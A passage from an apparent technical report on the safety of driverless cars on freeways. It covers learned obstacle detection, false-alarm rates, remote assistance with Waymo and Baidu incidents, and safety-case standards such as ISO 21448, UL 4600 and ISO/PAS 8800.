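with the speed in metres per second and the lengths in metres. In simulation, the detector found objects of kinds it had not met in training and labelled them by the danger they posed. At 65 mph, however, the zone would be 58 metres long plus the minimum distance. Unless that minimum were at least 27 metres, the car could not stop from the far end of the zone. The researchers call the rule a simplified first step, and they could lengthen the zone easily enough.

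A harder problem is that the label depends on where an object is, not on what it is made of. An empty cardboard box and a concrete block in the same place get the same label, although a car on a freeway should probably hit the box and avoid the block.

### Searching by name

Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed list with words an engineer supplies. Developers train them on images paired with text, so that a picture of a mattress and the word "mattress" produce similar strings of numbers. The detector compares each region of a new scene with each word and reports the close matches. An engineer can add "mattress" to the search without collecting new pictures.

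Someone still has to think of the word to type, and a developer who would never have collected pictures of chicken coops is unlikely to think of "chicken coop". General words such as "debris" cover more objects, but they describe no particular shape and probably match less precisely.

*Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) searches recorded drives for rare scenes using terms such as "debris", "orange drum" and "jersey barrier". Its detector keeps any match with a confidence above 0.15, including reflections and billboards, and vision-language models then check the matches against the images. The full system had a recall of 97%, compared with 48% for a simpler method that matches images to text. It was built for sorting recordings, where a false match wastes a little computing time. A moving car can't accept so many weak matches unless it can also check them within a fraction of a second.

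Language can also improve anomaly scores. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a rise from 46.0% to 69.5% in a measure close to AP on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 75.0% on the same part after adding text prompts for unfamiliar objects.

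SAFe instead lists the ordinary parts of a scene: road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky. It gives any image region that matches one of these words the lowest anomaly score in the image. Listing ordinary scenery is much easier than listing everything that might fall on it. But if the software mistakes the mattress for part of the road, the mattress also gets the lowest score and is missed. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, this step raised SAFe's AP from 77% to 81% but also its FPR95 from 6.7% to 11%, which is consistent with removing many false alarms and a few real obstacles.

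### Asking a model to describe the scene

A vision-language model can describe a scene in sentences as well as match words to it. For example, it might report that a mattress has fallen from the pickup ahead and that more objects may fall. Such models have broad general knowledge, so they may recognise an object that no driving dataset contains. Guillen-Perez warns that they miss small objects and sometimes report ones that aren't there, so his system combined them with a detector.

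They have also been poor at judging where things are, and a correct description of an object is of little use for planning if its position is wrong. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,000 clips of difficult driving, each 20 seconds long, from the vehicles of the self-driving company Motional. In each clip, something unusual made the vehicle change its behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extra training, correctly answered 69% of the multiple-choice questions about the geometry of these scenes, but when it had to give an object's coordinates, it was close enough only 2.4% of the time. Additional training on the dataset raised a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to 93% on the multiple-choice questions and 52% on the coordinates.

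Writing the description also takes time. Huang and colleagues compared a driving model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path with one that learned from the same kind of reasoning but did not write it out. The first took 1.7 seconds and the second 0.2. At 65 mph, a car travels 44 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds, about half of its stopping distance, and writing out the reasoning did not improve the planning score. Training on written reasoning raised the score from 65 to 73 out of 100 when the annotations covered locations, decisions and the likely results of alternative actions. Language may therefore be more useful for training these models than for running them, at least when the car has only a few seconds to react.

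### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

Every method described so far would find more mattresses if its developers lowered the threshold. The cost is false alarms. Suppose a detector examines 10 frames a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in 0.1% of them:

10 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour

At 65 mph, that is one false alarm every 1.8 miles. If each one caused hard braking, the car would endanger drivers behind it and be very unpleasant to ride in. Limiting such braking to once in 1,000 hours would require a false-alarm rate 36,000 times lower, or about three false alarms per 100 million frames.

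The benchmark tables give false-positive rates per point, and a low rate per point can still produce many false points per scan. An STU scan has about 99,000 scored points, so RGDB's FPR95 of 0.08% means about 79 false points per scan, compared with about 42 real ones. Grouping the points into objects removes most of the false ones, but RGDB still reported 331 false objects in 1,960 scans, or about one for every six scans. At 10 scans a second, that would be about 6,000 an hour. The true figure for ordinary driving may be much lower, because some of the 331 were probably real objects with badly drawn outlines.

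Developers can reduce false alarms by having the car brake only after alarms in several consecutive frames. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut false alarms from 36 an hour to one in about 28,000 hours. But a shadow or steel joint that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the following frame. The 36 false frames would then come in an average of 3.6 episodes, each averaging 10 frames. About 81% of episodes would last at least three frames, so the car would still brake needlessly about three times an hour.

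Waiting for an alarm in three frames in a row also delays the response to real obstacles. If the detector picks up the object every time, the two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 6 metres. If it picks up a distant mattress in only 60% of frames, with independent errors, the chance of an alarm in all three frames is 22%.

The benchmarks are far too small to show whether a detector has solved the problem of false alarms. Even if a detector reported no false objects in STU's 1,960 validation scans, the rule of three would rule out only rates above 0.15% per scan, or 55 false alarms an hour. The scans also come from only 19 sequences, so the real evidence would be weaker. It would take about 3,000 hours of ordinary driving with no needless braking to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 1,000 hours.

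A company with a fleet can collect 3,000 hours of driving fairly easily. Measuring how often the detector misses objects takes longer, because a car may drive for years without encountering a mattress on the road. Developers therefore have much better data on false alarms than on misses, and passengers complain every time a car brakes needlessly. Both encourage developers to raise the detection threshold. A car could also respond to a doubtful alarm by slowing down or asking for help, which would make false alarms less disruptive but no less frequent.

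### Cones and patrol cars

Even a perfect anomaly score would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed lanes, because only the arrangement of the cones is unusual. Traffic cones are in the training data, so each cone should get a low score, and so should the empty asphalt behind it. SAFe, for example, scores each small patch of an image separately before grouping the patches into objects, and no single patch of a coned-off lane is unusual.

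The patrol cars on Interstate 280 would have passed the same test. A detector that compared their weaving with normal traffic might have flagged it as abnormal, but the planner can't tell from a high anomaly score that it should stay behind them. Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately left collisions and unexpected driver behaviour out of STU, so even a score of 100% there wouldn't show that a detector can recognise them.

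nuReasoning comes closer to testing what these situations require, because its questions include what the car should do. Without extra training, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right driving decision 55% of the time, and the best of the models trained on the dataset did so 78% of the time. Work zones make up a large share of the clips. When Huang and colleagues limited them to a fifth of the training data, the planning score fell from 73 to 68. Some of that drop may simply reflect having less data, but varied examples of cones and lane closures probably help a planner in ways that a better detector could not.

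The planning test cannot show how police would respond to the model's driving, because it replays the recorded movements of everyone else on the road, whatever path the model chooses. If the model overtook a patrol car during a traffic break, for example, the officer in the recording would not swerve to block it.

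## Can a vehicle recognise a situation it cannot handle and get help in time?

When a driverless car meets something it cannot handle, it should detect the problem, make itself safe and request help from a remote operator. On a freeway, this fallback works much better for a car that has already stopped than for one approaching an obstacle, because the operator needs time to understand the scene and a car at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in ten seconds. If the software misjudges the situation with high confidence, the car will not request help.

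A car may need help because it has left its ODD, for instance when heavy rain begins. It may also need help on a permitted road in permitted weather, because its software cannot interpret what is ahead. These problems produce different warning signs, and in both cases the car still has to choose a safe response.

### Conditions a car can measure

To monitor an ODD, software repeatedly compares measurements with fixed limits. Satellite positioning and a map identify the road, a clock gives the hour, and a windscreen sensor gives a rough measure of rain. The car is inside its ODD only while every condition holds:

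inside ODD = (road permitted) and (hour permitted) and (speed ≤ limit) and (rain ≤ limit)

On a freeway, the monitor also has to predict conditions. If the next exit is three miles away, a car at 65 mph needs nearly three minutes to reach it, so the car should react before the rain reaches its operating limit. Forecasts and reports from cars farther along the road can provide early warning.

If a ladder falls into the lane, none of these measurements changes, so the monitor gives the same result as it would for an empty road. A better rain sensor or a more precise map would not change that.

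### Doubt inside the ODD

Inside the ODD, a car has to rely on signs that its software may be wrong, such as a high anomaly score, conflicting sensor readings or a label that keeps changing. Koopman considers this problem far from solved, because machine learning tends to be over-confident in edge cases.

When US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026, Waymo replied that its cars request help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of these requests themselves before anyone answers. Waymo therefore seems to have set a low threshold for requesting help when the software registers some doubt. This is little help when the software registers no doubt, because a car that mistakes a coned-off lane for an open one won't send a request.

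### When stopping is the safer choice

A car with doubts can carry on, slow down, stop in its lane or pull over. Let p be the probability that a doubtful object is a real danger, H the harm from hitting it, and S the harm from stopping needlessly. Stopping is better than carrying on when

pH > (1 − p)S

If hitting the object on a quiet street would do 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p is above about 1%. If a needless stop is ten times as dangerous on a freeway, the threshold rises to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and a freeway collision would also do more harm, which lowers the threshold. But a response tuned on city streets may still be wrong for a freeway.

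The formula also needs a realistic value of p. If the software estimates the danger at 0.1% when it is really 20%, the car will keep driving in both places.

### What a remote assistant needs

Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote assistance, except within very tight operating limits. He sets four requirements for it:

- The car has to recognise that it needs help.
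- The remote assistant has to understand the scene, which may mean reviewing earlier events, such as a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile back.
- The assistant needs enough time and authority to resolve the problem.
- The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by its assistants rare, because the car often cannot correct them.

In slides for a risk-assessment conference, Koopman (2026) adds that the car should reduce the risk before it calls for help.

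Koopman also says that every automated-vehicle incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. This is less informative than it sounds, because almost any driving mistake can count as a failure to ask for help in time. The list is more useful for working out which of the four failed in a particular case.

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after an assistant answered its query wrongly. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the assistant was in Novi, Michigan. The car had sent the right question and was standing still, so there was time to answer it properly.

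All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice, but his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is plausible for some kinds of advice, such as a suggested path, which a car can check against the objects it has detected. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was approaching. But if a car requests help with a question its software cannot resolve, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

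Markey's office also asks whether the assistant in the Austin case had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. Its report criticises Waymo for employing assistants in the Philippines, but this assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake.

Delayed video can mislead even a careful remote assistant. Axios reports an example from Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, in which a Waymo operator told a car to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the video but had already turned red.

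### What companies have disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, so even if the assistants were busy every second, they could spend an average of only about 10.6 seconds on each mile. People clearly aren't driving these cars remotely, but they could be answering a short request every few miles. The frequency of requests is unknown because all seven companies refused to disclose it.

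Waymo told Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the assistant's time to review the request. It gave no exact figure and no worst case. Most companies were more open about signal delay, which is only the time a message takes to travel one way. The table combines figures from their letters with figures they later gave Markey's office.

| Company | One-way signal delay | What remote staff can do |
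|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Answer questions and suggest paths; prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Not given | Change the car's path; drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Aurora | Not given | Give information and advice |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Approve or suggest a path |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre |
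| Nuro | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | Assess the scene and suggest a path |

Waymo's 2 mph tool is for cars stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. By February 2026, the company had never used it outside training. The tool would not have helped the Waymo that stopped on US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, because there was no shoulder to move onto.

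No federal standard governs remote assistance, and people disagree about how much safety depends on it. Aurora (2026) says its trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that does research for the US government, recommends treating remote assistance as safety-critical until enough evidence shows that it adds no risk. The Austin case supports MITRE's position, at least when the assistant's answer decides whether a car moves off.

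California's April 2026 rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff. The California DMV also requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, but that deadline does not apply to requests from the cars.

### Ten seconds at 65 mph

Suppose a car first detects an obstacle at a distance D. If it needs a distance d to stop from speed v, the time left before it must start its emergency stop is

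t = (D − d)/v

At 65 mph a car travels 29 metres a second and needs about 85 metres to stop. If it detects an obstacle 150 metres away, it has 2.2 seconds to decide before it must brake. To allow ten seconds for a remote answer, it would have to detect the obstacle from 375 metres. Koopman thinks a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene, and a 30-second wait would require detection from 957 metres.

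A loaded truck with Aurora's one-kilometre lidar would have about 29 seconds, but only for an object large enough to stand out at that range.

Faster connections would barely change this. Waymo's median delay from abroad is 250 milliseconds each way, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 7 metres. The same car travels 290 metres while a person thinks for ten seconds. Waymo says remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

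Remote help is more useful once the car has stopped. An assistant then has time to identify the object, as in SAE International's example of the empty bag. But the car may be waiting in fast traffic. The crash near the Golden Gate Bridge happened a little over two minutes after the Waymo stopped.

### The San Francisco power outage

Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

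In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles. Some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of the dark signals without stopping that long.

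Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for answers. Waymo has not published its request rate or staffing for that day, but a hypothetical example shows how a modest overload can cause long delays. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 160, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than eight minutes to reach an assistant.

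*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the 42 came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency thinks its records undercount the problems because staff were busy with the emergency.

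In its letter to Markey, Waymo calls remote assistance a "helpful safety redundancy". But at the dark signals, its cars waited until somebody answered their requests for help. They may have been safe from collisions while waiting, but the ambulance could not get past them.

A lower threshold for requesting help would make such an event worse. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, points out that the more readily cars request help, the more staff a company may suddenly need. Extra staff might not clear a jam quickly. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so assistants might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

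Freeways have no traffic lights, so this exact problem would not occur there, but a single fault can still stop many cars on fast roads. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) also reports passengers stranded on an expressway and minor collisions, but no injuries. Police suspected a system failure rather than a shortage of remote staff.

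### Surprises that last long enough to report

A company can warn its cars about some problems before they encounter them. A flood or a lane closure may last for hours, so once somebody has reported it, the company can mark the place on its map, and ODD monitoring can then check for it as a known condition. A false report also does less harm than a false alarm from a car's own detector, because the car can change its route well before it reaches the place instead of braking hard.

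Suppose a lane closure lasts six hours and one of the company's cars passes it every ten minutes. Without an alert, 36 cars reach the closure unwarned. If the company alerts the fleet 20 minutes after the first car's mistake, only about three do. If the obstacle is instead a mattress that a road crew removes after 20 minutes, the same alert comes too late to help any car. The alert never helps the first car, and if that car's software misinterprets the closure without registering any uncertainty, the company may not learn of the mistake until a person reports it.

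Waymo has adopted this approach for power failures. It now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. This should reduce the backlog in a similar outage, but the company has not published measurements of the effect.

Evidence that cars now need help less often is also incomplete. Waymo says that improvements have materially reduced its requests per mile, but gives no figures. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance, which is encouraging, but the share could also have fallen because other requests grew.

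Live warnings work only if they reach the cars and change their routes. During the San Francisco outage, the city messaged companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area around a fire. A Waymo still blocked a fire crew, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was on hold with the company, trying to have it moved. In March 2026, the city's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect such messages directly to its software, but at a public hearing its representative would not commit to doing so. The California rules adopted in April require companies to direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. At 65 mph, a car can travel more than two miles in that time. Waymo also improved its procedures for finding planned freeway closures, but its vehicles entered closures 11 more times in the autumn.

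For hazards that nobody has reported, slowing early is the more promising measure. Suppose a car at 65 mph detects a possible hazard 200 metres ahead. It has about 4 seconds before it must brake hard if it keeps its speed, but nearly 7 if it slows gently to 45 mph, at 2 m/s². That is still a short time for a remote assistant to help, but the car can observe the hazard with its sensors for longer and from closer, and any collision would be less severe. The benefit depends on detecting the hazard at 200 metres, and it disappears when a load falls from a truck 50 metres ahead.

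## What can be assured about learned perception in a restricted domain?

Before a company puts driverless cars on a freeway, it has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers make that argument in a safety case, a structured set of evidence-backed claims about a particular use. Testing a learned detector can support claims about the kinds of object tested at the distances tested, and it can put an upper limit on how often things go wrong overall. But testing can't show that the detector will handle whatever turns up on a freeway, however narrow the ODD is.

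A simple safety case for a highway detector might run as follows:

1. The ODD description covers everything on the freeway that affects the detector.
2. The training and test data represent that ODD.
3. The detector performs well on the test data.
4. Therefore the risk is acceptable.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments at the British consultancy Adelard. They recommend recording the reasons to doubt each claim, which they call defeaters. Some defeaters are reasons to believe a claim is false, and others only weaken the support for it.

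A ladder on the road disproves the claim that the ODD description is complete, since ODD descriptions don't list objects. It also disproves the claim about data, because nobody collected pictures of ladders. It does not disprove the claim about performance, but only because the test data contain no ladders either.

A domain description that mentions both rain and pedestrians already covers a stranded motorist in a yellow raincoat. The problem here is in the data, and a good test score again does not reveal it.

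All three premises can be true and the conclusion still false when the vehicle meets a row of cones or a wrong-way driver. The detector may put a correct box around every cone while the planner steers between two of them. A safety case about detection alone cannot cover this kind of failure, so the safety case has to address how the whole vehicle behaves.

The performance claim has its own weakness because it usually rests on an average. A detector that finds 99% of labelled objects may find nearly every car at 30 metres but hardly any pallets at 85 metres.

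### Shrinking the ODD until the argument works

In 2020 Simon Burton and Richard Hawkins applied the same assurance framework to a Level 3 highway system and a Level 4 urban one. They said developers must narrow the ODD until they can make a convincing argument for it. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* uses similar reasoning. If a car's cameras work poorly in bright, low-angle sunlight, for instance, the ODD description should include lighting conditions.

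A highway makes parts of the safety argument easier, because developers can describe and record almost all of the road layout and test against a short list of normal manoeuvres. A Level 3 system can also rely on a driver to take over when problems develop slowly, such as worsening rain, but not when a load falls just ahead. The detector still has to work at much longer range than in a city. An urban Level 4 system has no driver to rely on and must handle far more situations, though it can more often stop safely.

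Removing junctions from the ODD does nothing for the claim about ladders. Reducing the speed does. Suppose a developer has good evidence that its detector finds solid obstacles from 50 metres away but not from farther. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop in time satisfies

v/2 + v²/12 = 50

which gives 21.7 metres a second, or about 48 mph. For a loaded truck braking at 3 m/s², the answer is about 35 mph. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore keep both vehicles well below normal freeway speed until the developer had better evidence at long range.

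### What ISO 21448 requires

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, deals with malfunctions. A detector that ignores a mattress because it has no category for mattresses is not malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, in which everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The industry calls this subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

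*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that the standard distinguishes two ways a design can fall short. Developers may not have specified what the vehicle should do, for example during a police traffic break. Or the technology may not be capable enough, as when too few lidar pulses return from a distant pallet. In either case, the weakness does no harm until some condition on the road triggers it.

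*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) traces what can happen when a car encounters a type of stop sign missing from the training data. The sign is the triggering condition, the network misreads it, and the car may fail to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. Similarly, a car can respond correctly to a mattress even when its detector labels it "vehicle".

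ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. They can deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the vehicle or excluding the scenario from the ODD. They first have to find the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving, and finding a scenario does not reduce its risk until they deal with it in one of those two ways.

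Since the search never ends, the standard also requires developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep checking it after release. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. A company first adopts a general criterion, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver. It then derives measurable targets for each class of scenario, such as at most one undesired event per million kilometres. By the rule of three, about 3 million kilometres without an event would support that target with 95% confidence, which is a manageable amount of driving.

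### A car that thinks it is on the motorway

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm also give an example of a failure at the boundary of a highway ODD. A car has a hands-off driver-assistance feature meant only for motorways. It is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but its software mistakenly locates it on the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car computes a bad path, leaves its lane and hits something.

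Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. This hazard fell below the lowest safety grade, partly because the driver was responsible for turning the feature on in the right place, and so ordinary quality control would be enough. Under ISO 21448, the hazard needed further assessment because it could cause an injury that the driver could not always prevent.

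Abbaspour and colleagues also write requirements for the software that checks whether the car is inside its ODD. The software must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second and begin a fallback if the score drops below 0.80.

Of the two accuracy limits, 99% is much the looser. Five scores a second makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit allows one. Even the stricter limit falls well short of the target of one undesired event in a million kilometres. A car at 65 mph covers about 1,050 kilometres in ten hours, so it could make almost a thousand false classifications in a million kilometres. The developer would have to show that no more than about one in a thousand of these leads to an undesired event.

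The requirements are a proof of concept, and Abbaspour and colleagues propose tightening them until test results meet the target. But the example shows that much of a safety case can depend on a number nobody has measured, even for a question as simple as which road the car is on.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case for the whole system and strongly recommends adding up the risks. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers tend to assess hazards one at a time and consider the vehicle safe when no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. That approach works badly with a long tail of rare hazards. Each of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second example would fall below almost any risk limit on its own, but together they produce a surprise every million miles.

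A sum of risks can include only the hazards somebody has listed, or an allowance for the rest. UL 4600 therefore accepts that a developer may still be quite uncertain about the risk at launch. It requires developers to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to check whether the safety case still holds. It also contains long lists of prompts to help those writing the safety case think of unusual conditions. A weakness is that they have considerable freedom to define what counts as safe.

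ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the AI components themselves. It requires developers to link each safety requirement for the AI to requirements on the data, and vice versa. If the detector has to find pallets at 85 metres, developers must be able to point to recordings of pallets at that distance. This should catch many gaps like the missing raincoats, provided someone has written a requirement about people in rainwear. It won't reveal missing data for an object that no requirement mentions.

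The standard also requires developers to monitor the AI in service and to approve any modified version again before release. The second requirement is valuable because Waymo's school-bus fault arrived in a software update. But *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle. The standard gives no specific method for connecting that analysis to a network's performance. If the vehicle analysis overlooked traffic breaks, careful work on the detector will not correct the omission.

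### Domains described in human words

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to the starting point of the simple safety case. People describe an ODD in terms of roads, weather and other traffic, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it works well may have quite different boundaries. In their example, a detector labels street art on a building as a bus, on a street that an ordinary ODD description would not have excluded.

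They think that tightening the description, testing more edge cases and adding training data will at best plug "a few more holes", and may make developers overconfident. They would rather examine the trained network to find where it fails, then design protections around those gaps. Developers would retrain the network only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to handle it, because retraining can move the boundaries again.

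Ryan and McDermid admit they do not know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal representations into conditions that a safety engineer can use. But their diagnosis fits the perception system that had trouble with bright yellow clothing, since few people would think to include clothing colours in an ODD. It also weakens the case for highways a little. People see freeways as a narrow domain, but in the network's internal representations, a freeway in low sun may be further from the training data than a city street at noon.

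Abrecht and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, catalogue fourteen safety concerns. They consider it practically impossible to list every relevant property of an open road, and nobody can specify images down to the pixel. They recommend using the ODD description to plan where and when to record, and relying on real driving rather than test tracks or synthetic images to capture details that nobody specified.

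Another of their concerns is that ordinary training gives each example the same weight, however much harm a mistake would do. Developers can correct this by adding weights to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = (1/n) Σ wᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here L measures how wrong the network's output f(xᵢ) is for example i, and wᵢ is that example's weight. Suppose a data set has a million labelled objects, ten of which are people in yellow raincoats. If all the errors are about equally large, those ten people account for 0.001% of the loss, so training does little to correct the errors on them. Giving each of them a weight of 1,000 raises their share to about 1%. But an object with no examples in the data set, such as a chicken coop, adds nothing to the loss whatever weight it is assigned.

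### Standards built on identified hazards

Koopman and Widen criticize the standards. ISO 21448 allows for surprises after release, but it still depends on developers finding and dealing with enough hazards beforehand to make the vehicle acceptably safe at release. That may be impossible when the distribution of hazards is heavy-tailed. They also object to limiting a safety case to a defined environment. A pilot can decide not to fly in bad weather, but a driverless car has to enforce its own limits and respond safely when something unforeseen takes it outside them.

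Their alternative is to define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which a limit on total risk is only one. One constraint might require the car to pull out of the traffic lanes when a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, whatever the software calculates about the chance of a collision. Another might keep cars off a road where an earlier robotaxi has become stuck. Such constraints would address many of the incidents that crash statistics leave out. But the car still has to recognise when a constraint applies, so a rule against entering closed lanes doesn't help if the car fails to recognise that a lane is closed.

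In the same paper, Koopman and Widen mention robotaxis that fail to realise that an apparently open lane is off limits, although the neighbouring lanes have "road closed" signs. People who followed the industry, at least, therefore knew of this hazard two years before seven Waymos drove between cones in the Bay Area. The long tail is a serious problem for the standards, but some recorded failures came from hazards that developers could have listed and had not yet learned to control.

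Researchers also disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from machine learning. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, attribute the uncertainty in safety assurance to both open surroundings and AI. Nolte and colleagues attribute more of it to the open surroundings, which would cause problems for conventional software too. That seems right for floods and traffic breaks, since a programmer who had never heard of a traffic break would not write a rule for one. It is less convincing for yellow clothing, because a network can learn from its examples to rely on colour when detecting pedestrians without its developers knowing, whereas a programmer would know if they had written a detector that did so. Replacing the learned detector would therefore solve some of the problem, but the simple safety case would still fail.

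### Requiring detection of any solid body

The developer could require the car to detect any solid body at least 15 centimetres high in its lane from 85 metres away, instead of listing the objects it must detect. This requirement covers sofas, cattle troughs and chicken coops, and engineers can test it. If a detector finds 300 objects out of 300, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1% with the same confidence, it would have to find 3,000 out of 3,000.

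Those percentages apply only to the population from which the engineers drew their test objects, so passing with 300 cubes like those in the rail-yard test would be little evidence about other shapes. Because of the height limit, a car could also meet the requirement and still drive over a ladder lying flat, which may be only 10 centimetres high.

The larger problem for now is that detectors cannot meet such a requirement. On the STU benchmark, the best methods missed about a third of the unfamiliar objects within 50 metres. A requirement about solid bodies also does not cover floodwater or the meaning of a row of cones.

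### Independent sensing channels

Another approach is to give the car two ways of finding an obstacle, such as a learned camera detector and a lidar check for anything that rises above the road. If each misses a fraction p of obstacles, the fraction that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 1% and no correlation, both channels miss 1 obstacle in 10,000. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about 1 in 900, so most of the benefit of the second channel is gone.

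The two channels' misses are probably somewhat correlated. A distant, low, dark object is hard for both sensors to detect, and if both channels use networks trained on the same recordings, they share gaps. Developers can measure the correlation, but they need about 2,700 test objects without a joint miss to rule out a joint miss rate of 1 in 900 with 95% confidence. The car must also act when only one channel reports something, which brings back the false alarms.

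Bloomfield and colleagues extend the idea beyond sensors. Their template surrounds a learned component with guards that check the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour, and can trigger a recovery action. A guard on behaviour could in principle stop a car from entering a closed lane even if the planner's chosen path led into it. But the guard would need its own reliable way of recognising the closure, or it would make the same mistake as the planner.

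### Causal models of the environment

A list of ODD limits does not show how the conditions interact. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a formal model of the circumstances in which a system can operate safely. It combines fixed rules, probabilities and causes. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of the variables that cause it, plus some random variation. For a freeway camera, part of the model might be

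glare = f(sun height, road direction, cloud, u)

detection distance = g(glare, object size, object colour, u′)

where u and u′ stand for the random variation. An engineer can then change one variable and follow the effects. If low sun reduces the detection distance to 60 metres on a westbound stretch, for example, the model shows that the car cannot stop in time from 65 mph, and the company can lower its speed there in the evening.

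This is much more useful than a flat list because it gives the reason for each ODD limit and makes assumptions visible so people can check them. But people have to choose the model's variables, so it leaves out any cause they didn't think of. Ryan and McDermid's objection also applies, since engineers would describe the object by its size and colour, while the network may be responding to something else.

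### Estimating the risk that remains

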